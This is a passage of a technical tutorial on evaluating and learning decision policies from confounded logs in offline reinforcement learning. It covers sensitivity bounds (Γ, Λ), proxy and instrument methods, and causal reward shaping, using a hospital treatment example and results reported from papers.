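Recording the missing variable can worsen coverage because it divides the patients into smaller groups. In the hospital example, adding severity corrects the estimate but lowers the effective sample size from 500 to 320.

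A policy can have both problems at once, as the six patients in Ji and colleagues' replication may show. Six patients are too few for a reliable estimate. Doctors may also depart from a common treatment for a reason that isn't in the record, so even 600 such patients might not have shown what the high doses would do for the others.

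## Putting bounds on a policy's value when the confounder is unrecorded

In sensitivity analysis, a developer assumes a limit on how strongly an unrecorded variable influenced the logged decisions, then calculates the highest and lowest values a policy could have within that limit. The limit has to be assumed because the strength of the influence can't be determined from the log. The procedure has four steps.

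1. Choose a limit Γ on how much the hidden variable can change the odds of a logged decision.
2. Calculate the worst and best values of each policy that are consistent with both the log and Γ.
3. Raise Γ from 1 until the ranges no longer favour one policy.
4. Decide whether confounding of that strength is plausible.

### What Γ limits

Take two patients with the same recorded history h but different values, u and u′, of the hidden variable. For any two actions a and a′, the assumption is

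[π_b(a | h, u) / π_b(a′ | h, u)] ÷ [π_b(a | h, u′) / π_b(a′ | h, u′)] ≤ Γ.

In this model, two patients with the same recorded history can differ in their odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ = 2 and one patient has a 50% chance of treatment, the other's chance must lie between 33% and 67%. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed the model for a single decision, and Namkoong and colleagues extended it to sequences of decisions.

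In the hospital example, half of the patients got the treatment and 58% of them survived. To evaluate "treat everyone", we also need the share p of the untreated patients who would have survived with treatment. If the odds of treatment differ by at most a factor of Γ between any two kinds of patient, then by Bayes' rule the odds of surviving with treatment also differ by at most Γ between the treated and untreated groups. Therefore

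0.58 / (0.58 + 0.42Γ) ≤ p ≤ 0.58Γ / (0.58Γ + 0.42).

At Γ = 2, p lies between 0.41 and 0.73. The policy's value is 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × p, so it lies between 0.49 and 0.66. The same calculation for "treat nobody" starts from the 72% survival of the untreated.

| Γ | Treat everyone | Treat nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| 1.86 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.65 to 0.77 |
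| 2 | 0.49 to 0.66 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| 3.3 | 0.44 to 0.70 | 0.58 to 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.33 to 0.77 | 0.43 to 0.85 |
| True value | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The two ranges first meet at Γ = 1.86. At that strength, the log is consistent with a treatment that has no effect, with 65% of patients surviving whatever the doctors decide. The design sensitivity is the Γ at which a bound crosses a threshold that matters for the decision.

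The bounds can mislead if the chosen Γ is too small. A developer who considered 1.5 the largest plausible Γ would wrongly conclude that treating nobody is better, even after allowing for hidden confounding. The range for "treat everyone" still excludes the true value of 0.70 at Γ = 2, and includes it only once Γ reaches about 3.3.

The actual Γ in this example is 16, the ratio of the doctors' odds of treating severe cases (4 to 1) to their odds of treating mild ones (1 to 4). The range includes the policy's true value at a much smaller Γ because the worst case is a hidden variable that determines who would survive, whereas severity only changes the chances. Γ limits how much the hidden variable affects decisions but not how much it affects outcomes, so the ranges are often wider than they need to be.

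With no limit on Γ, the ranges are 0.29 to 0.79 for treating everyone and 0.36 to 0.86 for treating nobody. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind, which the thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes as credible but potentially conservative. Namkoong and colleagues consider them too wide to show which of two actions is better. (All of these ranges assume unlimited data. In a real log, sampling error makes both ends uncertain.)

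### One confounded decision in a sequence

Bias can build up over many confounded decisions, so Namkoong and colleagues' method assumes that the hidden variable influences only one decision, at a known step. The method uses importance weights for the other decisions.

A naive lower bound divides every positive total reward by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. For "treat everyone" at Γ = 2, this gives 0.29 instead of 0.49, partly because it discounts the survival of treated patients, which the log records directly.

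Namkoong and colleagues instead apply the worst case only to patients who didn't get the new policy's action at the confounded step. They estimate it by fitting a prediction f(h) to the rewards y of the patients who did get that action, using the loss

½(y − f)² if y ≥ f, and ½Γ(y − f)² if y < f.

The loss weights overestimates Γ times as heavily as underestimates, which lowers the prediction. In the hospital example, the best prediction equals 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.42Γ), the lower limit on p. With longer sequences, y also includes the importance weights of the later decisions. An ordinary supervised learning method can fit f, even when states and rewards are continuous. This approach requires one fit for each action at the confounded step, whereas bounding every sequence of actions separately would require 32,768 fits for five decisions with eight actions each.

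The method was tested in a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states and up to five decisions. Two policies differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the first step, and giving them was better. The simulated doctors' first decision depended on a hidden variable with Γ = 5, so otherwise similar patients had either a 31% or a 69% chance of getting antibiotics. The lower bound for giving antibiotics stayed above the upper bound for withholding them up to Γ = 5.6. With the naive bound, the ranges met at Γ = 1.75. Only the new method could therefore support the right choice at the true level of confounding.

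In that test, the ordinary estimate also ranked the policies correctly, although it exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics. A second simulator modelled speech therapy for children with autism. One policy started with a therapist and added a speech-generating device for children who responded slowly, and the other used the device from the start. Clinicians decided who got the device at week 12 based partly on unrecorded impressions, with Γ = 2. In one case, the ordinary estimate favoured the first policy, although the second was better. The lower bound at Γ = 2 showed that confounding alone could explain the first policy's apparent advantage. When the researchers changed the simulator so that the first policy was better, the method supported that ranking up to Γ = 4.2.

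These tests suited the method, because the simulated confounding affected only one decision and the logs covered the policies' actions well. Namkoong and colleagues found that coverage became a problem beyond about ten decisions. Allowing even two to five confounded decisions creates a harder optimisation problem, which their method can't solve.

### The marginal model and sharp bounds

Much later work uses a different measure of confounding, the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It compares the odds of an action for patients with a given hidden value with the average odds for everyone who has the same record x:

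1/Λ ≤ odds(a | x, u) / odds(a | x) ≤ Λ.

Papers often write Γ for this limit too, so comparing numbers across papers requires checking how each one defines Γ. In the hospital example, the average odds of treatment are 1 and the odds in severe cases are 4, so Λ is 4 while Rosenbaum's Γ is 16. In general, a limit of Λ allows a Γ of up to Λ².

At Λ = 2, the best case for "treat everyone" gives double weight to a third of the treated patients, all survivors, and half weight to the rest, so p = 0.79. The worst case gives double weight to a third who all died and half weight to the rest, so p = 0.29. The policy's value therefore lies between 0.435 and 0.685, a wider range than at Γ = 2.

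*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) calls a valid bound sharp if no tighter bound is also valid. The range just given is sharp because we required the weights to average 1, as they must when they make one group of patients represent another. Without that requirement, we could count every survivor twice and get p = 1.16, meaning that 116% of the untreated patients would have survived.

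A loose bound can lead to a different choice of policy. An earlier method by Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou, for problems with one decision, searches for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over a baseline, calculated under the least favourable weights. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, show that the method's bound is loose, which makes the resulting policies too cautious. Hess and colleagues add that the optimisation can be unstable and that the estimates vary more than necessary.

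Both 2025 papers replace the search over weights with a formula. They bound the average outcome of each action for each kind of patient, then average these bounds, weighted by the new policy's action probabilities. Both also correct for errors in the fitted models, such as the one that estimates the chance of treatment. Hess and colleagues' estimator works with more than two treatments and is "efficient", meaning that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance in large samples. If Λ is too small, the range can still exclude the true value, as even the sharp range does in the hospital example until Λ reaches about 2.3.

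### Confounding at every step

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) handles tasks without a fixed end by weighting individual states instead of whole runs. Let w(s) be how often the new policy visits state s, divided by how often the behaviour policy does. If we knew the behaviour policy's true action probabilities, we could find w from the condition that the weighted flow into each state must match that state's weight. Under the marginal model, we know only a range for each of those probabilities. Each w that satisfies the condition for some probabilities in these ranges gives a possible value of the new policy.

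Kallus and Zhou prove that the resulting interval is sharp. A linear program can quickly check whether a particular w is possible, but finding the most extreme w is much harder. An exact reformulation grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, so Kallus and Zhou search by gradient descent instead. If the search stops before reaching the true extreme, the interval is too narrow.

*Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) handles larger problems with a robust version of fitted-Q iteration, a common offline method. Fitted-Q iteration starts at the last decision and works backwards, training a model to predict the reward plus the value of the best next action.

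1. Estimate from the log how often the behaviour policy takes each action in each state.
2. For each logged step, starting with the last, add the reward to the worst-case value of the best next action.
3. Fit a model of the cut-off below which the worst 1/(1 + Λ) of these totals lie.
4. Fit the worst-case value, α × (average total) + (1 − α) × (average of the totals below the cut-off), where α = π_b + (1 − π_b)/Λ.
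5. Choose the action with the highest worst-case value, then repeat steps 2 to 4 for the decision before.

For "treat everyone" at Λ = 2, α is 0.75 and all of the worst third of treated patients died, so step 4 gives 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.435. This matches the lower end of the sharp range.

Small errors in the cut-off can ruin the result when Λ is large, so Bruns-Smith and Zhou add a correction that removes most of their effect. In a simulation with 25 state variables and Λ = 15, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the estimated worst-case value from 433 to 2.7 and the share of wrong actions from 8.2% to 0.004%.

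Bruns-Smith and Zhou assume that the hidden variable has no memory, for example because it is drawn afresh at each step. This rules out the coin example, where one hidden coin influenced all ten decisions. Under this assumption, the next recorded state should depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones, and developers can test whether it does. Kallus and Zhou make a weaker assumption, which excludes hidden variables that past actions influence but, they say, allows one that stays fixed for each person, such as socio-economic status.

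The bounds can still be wide for long tasks. In a simple model where each state is a multiple θ of the previous one plus noise, Bruns-Smith and Zhou show that the gap between the ordinary and worst-case values is at most proportional to log Λ. This limit grows roughly linearly with the length of the task if θ is between −1 and 1, but exponentially if θ is larger than 1. The length of the task may therefore matter more than the strength of the confounding at each step.

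Bruns-Smith and Zhou also applied the method to sepsis records from MIMIC-III, a public intensive-care database, with a reward of +1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death. At Λ = 2, the average worst-case value of the ordinary learned policy was slightly negative. They conclude that this policy might do more harm than good, but a negative value means only that deaths could outnumber discharges. It doesn't show that the doctors did better. A policy trained for the worst case still had a positive average at Λ = 2, but its values were mostly negative at Λ = 3. These bounds may be looser than necessary because the data has 25 possible actions and the method gives sharp bounds only for two.

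As Λ rose from 1 to 2.5, the policy trained for the worst case left many more patients untreated, but it also gave both fluids and vasopressors to more than ten times as many patients.

### How to choose Γ

No test on the log can show whether the chosen limit is right. Namkoong and colleagues recommend consulting the people who made the decisions. A doctor may find it hard to name an odds ratio, but can say how much the chances of treatment could differ between two patients with identical records. An answer of "30% for one and 70% for the other" means Γ is about 5.4.

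Recorded variables can serve as a benchmark for choosing Λ. Jin and colleagues did this for Head Start, a US preschool programme for children from low-income families, using records of 3,826 children. They left out each recorded variable in turn and measured how much the estimated odds of enrolment changed for each child. The 95th percentile of these changes was 3.6 for family income, 2.6 for the mother's test score and 1.5 for the child's sex. They set Λ to the largest, 3.6.

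This benchmark assumes that the hidden variable matters no more than the strongest recorded one. This assumption would fail in the hospital example if the log contained only weak predictors of treatment, because severity changes the odds of treatment so much. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe a researcher who finds that smoking has a Λ of 1.5 and sets the limit at 3, reasoning that no hidden variable has twice the explanatory power of smoking. Odds ratios multiply, so two independent factors as strong as smoking could change the odds by up to 1.5² = 2.25. A limit of 3 is higher than that, but several hidden factors together could exceed it.

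A partly randomised study can provide another benchmark for Λ. In a US job-training study, eligibility was random, but about 23% of people didn't follow their assignment. Jin and colleagues used eligibility as an instrument to get separate bounds on the effect of training. They then chose the smallest Λ whose lower bounds were no higher than the instrument-based ones for 80% of the people. This gave 2.5 when they bounded the effect of training and 4.5 when they bounded earnings with and without it. At Λ = 2.5 and above, the policy with the best worst-case earnings would train only about 4.6% of people, which Jin and colleagues consider too few to be useful.

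### If the bounds are too wide to decide

That result supports the common objection that sensitivity analysis, at a realistic Γ, often gives ranges too wide to show which policy is better. In the hospital example at Γ = 16, either policy could be much better than the other. But the narrower estimate ranks the policies in the wrong order, and a wide range can still affect what the hospital does.

In the log, 65% of the patients survived, so the value of current practice needs no bounds. At Λ = 2, the sharp ranges are 0.435 to 0.685 for treating everyone and 0.58 to 0.79 for treating nobody. Both ranges start below 0.65, so neither policy is certain to beat the doctors, and a hospital that wants a guarantee should let them keep deciding. The ordinary estimate favors treating nobody, which would lower survival to 60%. Leaving the decision to the doctors avoids that loss but also misses the 70%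 survival from treating everyone. The July 2026 version of Jin and colleagues' paper includes a rule of this kind, which overrides people's existing choices only if the bounds justify it.

The bounds also give a rule that minimises the largest possible loss compared with the best choice. At Λ = 2, treatment could change survival by between −35.5 and +10.5 percentage points. The rule then treats 10.5 / (10.5 + 35.5) = 23% of patients, chosen at random, which limits the possible loss to about 8 points. The true survival rate would be 62%, lower than the doctors' 65%, because the rule ignores the severity that the doctors can see.

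Some recommendations are also stable over a wide range of Λ. In the Head Start data, the ordinary method enrolled no children in the programme, while the policy with the best worst-case test scores enrolled a disadvantaged group at every value of Λ tried from 1.5 to 4. This stability doesn't prove that the second policy is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these methods as a way to show how quickly a recommendation changes as hidden bias grows.

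*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) advises developers whose logs have poor coverage to report intervals and delay deployment until they can collect more data. The same advice applies when sensitivity bounds are wide, provided the new data include the unrecorded confounder, such as severity in the hospital example.

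## Learning policies from confounded logs: proxies, instruments, caution and new experiments

If the bounds on a policy's value are too wide to support a decision, a developer can look for extra structure in the log or collect new data. How much more the developer can learn from the log depends partly on how the hidden variable behaves over time.

### When a larger log leads to the right value

An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the log grows. In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) worked out when consistent estimates are possible with a hidden variable that influences the decisions and the next state, but not the reward directly.

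If the hidden variable is redrawn at every step, like an accident during treatment, no method is consistent without further information. The proof constructs two worlds with identical logs. In one version, the decision-maker takes an action 60% of the time for one value of the hidden variable and 40% for the other, so Γ is 2.25. In both logs, a good state follows the action half the time. But a policy that always takes the action reaches the good state in 60% of steps in one world and 40% in the other, or an average of 12 and 8 times over 20 steps. This gap grows with the number of steps, and a limit on Γ narrows it but doesn't close it.

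Kausik and colleagues use the fact that a run can reveal the hidden variable if that variable stays fixed throughout the run, like a genetic condition.

1. Sort the runs into groups in which the states change in similar ways.
2. Estimate the new policy's value within each group by an ordinary method.
3. Average these values, weighted by the size of each group.

In the hospital example, suppose the recorded course of the illness separated severe cases from mild ones. Treated patients survive 50% of the time in the severe group and 90% in the mild group. The groups are equally large, so the estimated survival rate for treating everyone is 70%, which is correct. The method requires knowing the number of groups, and the groups must respond differently in at least one common situation. Each run must also be long enough to identify its group.

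Kausik and colleagues tested this method in a sepsis simulator by hiding which patients had diabetes. They also hid blood glucose while sorting patients into groups, because it would have made the task too easy. With runs of up to 60 steps, the method clearly did better than methods that ignored the hidden variable, although the result depended on the sorting algorithm. Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating one, because the policy must work without knowing a patient's group. That problem is NP-hard, so their search may settle on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

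Many hidden variables change over time but depend on their own past. Fitted-Q evaluation, the version of fitted-Q iteration that evaluates a given policy, can then fail even if the decision-maker ignored the hidden variable (Γ = 1), because the recorded state does not summarise everything in the past that matters for the future. Kausik and colleagues give an example where the true value grows in proportion to the number of steps but the estimate grows only logarithmically, even with unlimited data. Importance sampling would still be unbiased there, because it only needs the right action probabilities.

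Bennett and Kallus (2021), in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, cite a result that evaluation works under very general confounding if the log includes the probability with which the decision-maker chose each action. In the hospital example, logging the doctors' probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would give the correct weights of 1.25 and 5, even without a record of severity. Doctors don't write down these probabilities, but software that makes decisions can easily store them.

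### Proxies for the hidden variable

A log may lack the hidden variable but contain measurements that reflect it. Suppose the hospital recorded two such proxies for severity:

- Z is whether the patient's blood pressure was low on arrival. It was low in 90% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones.
- W is whether a nurse's note describes the patient as very ill. This was so in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones.

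The analyst doesn't know these percentages and sees only the following figures for treated patients.

| | Patients | Nurse's note says "very ill" | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure on arrival | 400 | 74% | 54% |
| Normal pressure on arrival | 100 | 44% | 74% |

The analyst looks for a function h of the nurse's note that has the same average as survival in both rows. This is called an outcome bridge function:

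0.74 · h(very ill) + 0.26 · h(not very ill) = 0.54

0.44 · h(very ill) + 0.56 · h(not very ill) = 0.74

The solution is h(very ill) = 0.37 and h(not very ill) = 1.03. These values are not survival rates, and one is above 1. But because the note depends only on severity, h also has the right average among severe cases (0.5) and among mild ones (0.9). Half of all patients have a "very ill" note, so the estimate for treating everyone is 0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1.03 = 0.70, which is correct. The same calculation for untreated patients gives the correct 0.60.

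An action bridge function q uses the other proxy to replace the missing importance weights. Here, q is 0.5 for treated patients who arrived with low pressure and 8 for those who arrived with normal pressure. The weighted estimate is (400 × 0.5 × 0.54 + 100 × 8 × 0.74) / 1,000 = 0.70 again. Using the proxy reduces the effective sample size to 154, compared with 320 if the log included severity.

The method requires the two proxies to be unrelated among patients of equal severity. Z can influence the treatment but must not directly affect survival, while W can affect survival but must not influence the treatment or be affected by it. The nurse's note therefore can't serve as W if doctors read it before choosing the treatment.

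Weak proxies are also a problem because they magnify small estimation errors. Suppose the nurse writes "very ill" for 52% of severe cases and 48% of mild ones. If the analyst overestimates the share of such notes in the second row by one percentage point, the estimate for treating everyone rises from 0.70 to 0.86. With the original note, the same error changes the estimate by less than 0.01.

### Proxies in sequences of decisions

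Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, showed that the observations in a sequence can serve as proxies for a hidden state. If the state changes gradually, the previous and current observations both reflect it. At each step, their formula inverts a matrix of the probabilities of each current observation given the previous one and the action. There must be at least as many possible observations as hidden states. If there are two of each, the matrix can be inverted only if the previous observation changes the probability of the current one, whatever the action. This fails if the hidden state is redrawn independently at every step, because the previous observation is then unrelated to the current state.

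The formula also sums over every possible recorded history, and a ten-step task with two observations and two actions has about a million of them. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore developed a variant for problems where part of the state is recorded, which needs smaller matrices. They tested it on simulated patients whose doctor reacted to mood and to an impression of how the patient looked, neither of which was recorded. A setting from 0 to 1 controlled how much these hidden variables mattered. Above 0.3, importance sampling ranked a new policy above the doctor's even though the new policy was worse, while the proxy-based estimate stayed close to the true value.

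That test used ten million runs of only four steps each. Tennenholtz and colleagues also looked for less favourable cases. In one, the matrices were almost impossible to invert and the estimates became erratic under strong confounding. In another, importance sampling was unbiased despite the confounding.

Bennett and Kallus replace the matrices with bridge functions that machine-learning methods can fit, so the observations can be continuous. They combine the outcome and action bridges in one estimate. Its error depends on the product of the two bridges' errors, so moderate errors in both do little harm. The new policy must not use the action-side proxy, so the choice of proxies limits which policies a developer can evaluate.

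| Action-side proxy (Z) | Outcome-side proxy (W) | What the new policy may use |
|---|---|---|
| Previous observation, action and reward | Current observation | Only the current observation |
| Observation from k steps ago | Current observation | Everything recorded since then |
| A separate measurement of the hidden state | The rest of the current observation | Everything except that measurement |

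The method in the last row suits robots whose logs include an expensive sensor that the deployed robot won't have. In the middle row, a larger k allows the policy a longer memory but weakens the proxies.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their offline method, which adjusts for proxies, earns 65% higher reward under confounding, but they also built the benchmark. Proxies can also help when the log may have recorded the wrong action, such as a drug that a doctor ordered but nobody gave. Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026) use the next state as a proxy for this problem in *Learning from the Unseen*.

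### Instruments

An instrument is a recorded variable that changes the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and is unrelated to the hidden variable. In an example from *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, holidays raise both airline ticket prices and sales, so a learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales. Fuel costs change ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly, so the price changes they cause reveal the true effect of price on sales.

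A doctor's habitual preference for a treatment may serve as an instrument, for example if the hospital randomly assigns patients to either a doctor who is eager to use the treatment or one who is cautious about it.

| | Severe cases treated | Mild cases treated | All cases treated | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager doctor | 90% | 30% | 60% | 66% |
| Cautious doctor | 70% | 10% | 40% | 64% |

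The eager doctor's treatment rate is 20 percentage points higher, and the survival rate of that doctor's patients is 2 points higher. If treatment is the only reason for the difference in survival, it raises survival by 2/20 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, which is correct. Overall survival is 65% with half the patients treated, so treating everyone would give 70% and treating nobody would give 60%.

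If the eager doctor also gave antibiotics sooner and this saved another 2% of patients, the estimate would double to 20 points. We can't rule this out from the log. If treatment helps some patients more than others, the estimate applies mainly to those whose treatment depends on which doctor they get.

Even a valid instrument needs a lot of data. With 500 patients per doctor, the 2-point difference in survival has a standard error of 3 points. Dividing by the 20-point difference in treatment (0.2) multiplies both numbers by five, so the estimated effect is 10 points with a standard error of 15.

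*Instrumental Variable Value Iteration for Causal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the idea to sequences of decisions.

1. Fit a model that predicts the next state x′ from features φ of the current state x and action a. Choose its weights W so that the errors average zero for every value of the instrument z:

   E[x′ − W φ(x, a) | z] = 0.

2. Start at the last decision and work backwards. The value of an action is its reward plus the expected value of the next state under the fitted model, and the policy picks the action with the highest value.

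Ordinary regression would instead choose W to make the errors unrelated to the action, which gives the wrong W under hidden confounding. *Instrumental Variables in Causal Inference and Machine Learning* (2022) classifies the equation in step 1 as a conditional moment restriction, like the equations used earlier to copy a confounded expert.

The algorithm takes the reward function as given and requires an instrument for every logged decision. A doctor's preference may serve as this instrument if patients see different doctors during their stay, but not if the hospital transfers sicker patients to particular doctors. The algorithm also assumes that the next state is a linear function of the chosen features, so poor features lead to a wrong model even with a perfect instrument.

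### Caution when the log has no proxy or instrument

Without extra structure, a developer can still avoid actions whose value depends heavily on information missing from the log. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) does this by training several models of the world, each with its own hidden variable and all compatible with the log. The more the models disagree about an action's value, the larger the penalty the learner subtracts from it. Disagreement caused by hidden confounding remains however large the log is, unlike the disagreement in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, which comes from a shortage of data and shrinks as the log grows.

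In the two coin worlds from the beginning, never acting gives a good outcome half the time. Always acting gives one half the time in world 1 and three quarters of the time in world 2, for an average of 0.625. A disagreement penalty of more than 0.125 makes the learner prefer never acting, although acting is at least as good in both worlds. Penalising disagreement therefore also penalises possible benefits. A rule based on the worst case would rank the two policies equally, and a rule that minimises the largest possible loss relative to the better policy in each world would select acting.

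The method improved performance on simulated and real-world tasks, including some where standard algorithms failed because of strong confounding. All the tests were medically motivated. Training many compatible models may take a lot of compute for large problems, and the penalty depends on which models the developer trains. If those models all share a wrong assumption about the hidden variable, their predictions may agree on a bad action. Unlike Γ bounds, a penalty doesn't give the developer a guaranteed range for the policy's value.

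### Using the log to guide new experience

New experiments remove the need for most of these assumptions. If the hospital randomly chose half of about 250 patients to treat, the treated half would have the higher survival rate about 95% of the time. Comparing the patients of eager and cautious doctors would require about 6,200 patients to give the same confidence.

For tasks that require much more exploration, the log can suggest where to look. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use a confounded log only to calculate an upper bound V̄ on how much reward is possible from each state. Their causal Bellman equation is

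V̄(s) = maxₐ { p(a | s) · [R(s, a) + γ · E V̄(s′)] + (1 − p(a | s)) · [b + γ · max V̄(s′)] }.

Here p(a | s) is how often the logged decision-maker chose action a in state s, R is the average reward in the log, b is the highest possible reward, and γ discounts later rewards. The equation uses the observed results where the decision-maker chose a and assumes the best possible result in all other cases. With one decision and survival as the reward, the bound in the hospital example is 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.79 for treating everyone and 0.86 for treating nobody. These are the upper ends of the ranges with no limit on Γ, so the bound is valid but loose.

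A learner then practises in the environment and receives a shaped reward,

r′ = r + γ · V̄(s′) − V̄(s),

which encourages it to move to states with a higher bound. Over a run, the added terms cancel except for those at the start and the end, so they don't change which policy is best. A bad bound can slow learning down, but given enough practice the learner can still find the best policy.

Juliani and colleagues tested this in 18 simulated robot settings. The logs came from agents with all their sensors, while the learner lacked at least one. The researchers compared causal shaping with shaping based on conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that assumes no hidden confounding, and with a learner that had memory but no shaping.

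| | No shaping | Shaping from CQL | Memory, no shaping | Causal shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper without its thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper without any joint or torso angles | 304 | 557 | 460 | 305 |
| HalfCheetah without its front-tip angle | 2,013 | 2,039 | 7,957 | 2,055 |
| Ant without its forward velocity | 3,084 | 2,792 | 994 | 3,389 |
| Mean of 18 settings, relative to no shaping | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
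| Median of 18 settings, relative to no shaping | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.09 |

Causal shaping helped more consistently than the alternatives, but the typical gain was small. Much of its higher mean comes from one Hopper setting in which the scores varied enormously (1,442 ± 1,449), and without it the mean falls from 1.29 to 1.14. Memory worked far better where the learner could infer the missing measurement from earlier ones, and failed on the more complex robots. Juliani and colleagues didn't test memory and causal shaping together.

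The experiments also go beyond what the theory covers. The equation assumes that the hidden variable is redrawn at every step, but a joint angle carries over from one step to the next. Continuous actions required several approximations, such as averaging over logged actions instead of taking the maximum, so the learned bound may not be a true upper bound. The learner also practised for one to three million steps, which is feasible in a simulator but not with patients.

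### Logs from other populations

A hospital may have only logs from other hospitals, whose patients and procedures differ from its own. Liao and colleagues combine two confounded logs when neither matches the place where the policy will be used. They need a recorded variable W that the action can't influence, such as whether a patient was frail on arrival. One log must come from a hospital where treatment works as it does in the new one for patients with the same W and the same recorded context x. The other must come from a hospital where W is as common as in the new one for each x. The expected reward of action a is then

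g(a, x) = Σ_w h(w, a, x) · p₂(w | x),

where h is the effect on reward learned from log 1 and p₂ is the frequency of w in log 2.

For example, suppose log 1 shows that treated patients survive 50% of the time if frail and 90% if not. If half the patients in log 1's hospital are frail, treating everyone there gives 70% survival. If log 2 shows that only 30% of patients are frail in hospitals like the new one, the estimate for the new hospital is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 78%.

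Because log 1 is confounded, simple averages can't be used to estimate h. Liao and colleagues estimate it with instruments for both the action and W. To allow for sampling error, they then consider all the models that fit the data well enough and choose the policy with the best worst-case value across those models.

In a simulation with four states, four actions and five steps, the learned policy's loss compared with the best policy fell from 0.119 with 1,000 runs per log to 0.005 with 32,000. Simply pooling the logs gave a loss of about 0.44 regardless of the amount of data. Leaving out the instruments gave a loss of about 0.055, and using only log 1 gave 0.02 to 0.04. Both are lower than the full method's loss at 1,000 runs, so a biased method may do better when there is little data.

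Liao and colleagues designed the simulation to satisfy their assumptions, then varied some conditions in a simpler version with one decision. Weaker instruments, a reward model of the wrong form and larger differences between populations all increased the loss. In real applications, it is also hard to know which parts of two hospitals' practice match those of a third. Researchers can't determine this from the logs if the third hospital has no data of its own.

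### Matching the method to the data

| What is available | Method | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Long runs, with a hidden variable that stays fixed in each | Sort the runs into groups and evaluate the policy in each | Real logs, where nobody knows the number of groups |
| Two separate proxies for the hidden variable | Bridge functions | Whether the proxies are unrelated once the hidden variable is fixed |
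| An instrument for every decision | Instrumental value iteration | Whether the instrument affects outcomes only through the action |
| Only a log, with no proxy or instrument | Delphic offline reinforcement learning | Tasks outside medicine |
| A log and a safe place to practise | Causal reward shaping | Camera images, physical robots and a combination with memory |
| Two logs from other populations, with instruments and a variable the action can't influence | Transportable offline reinforcement learning | Real data of any kind |
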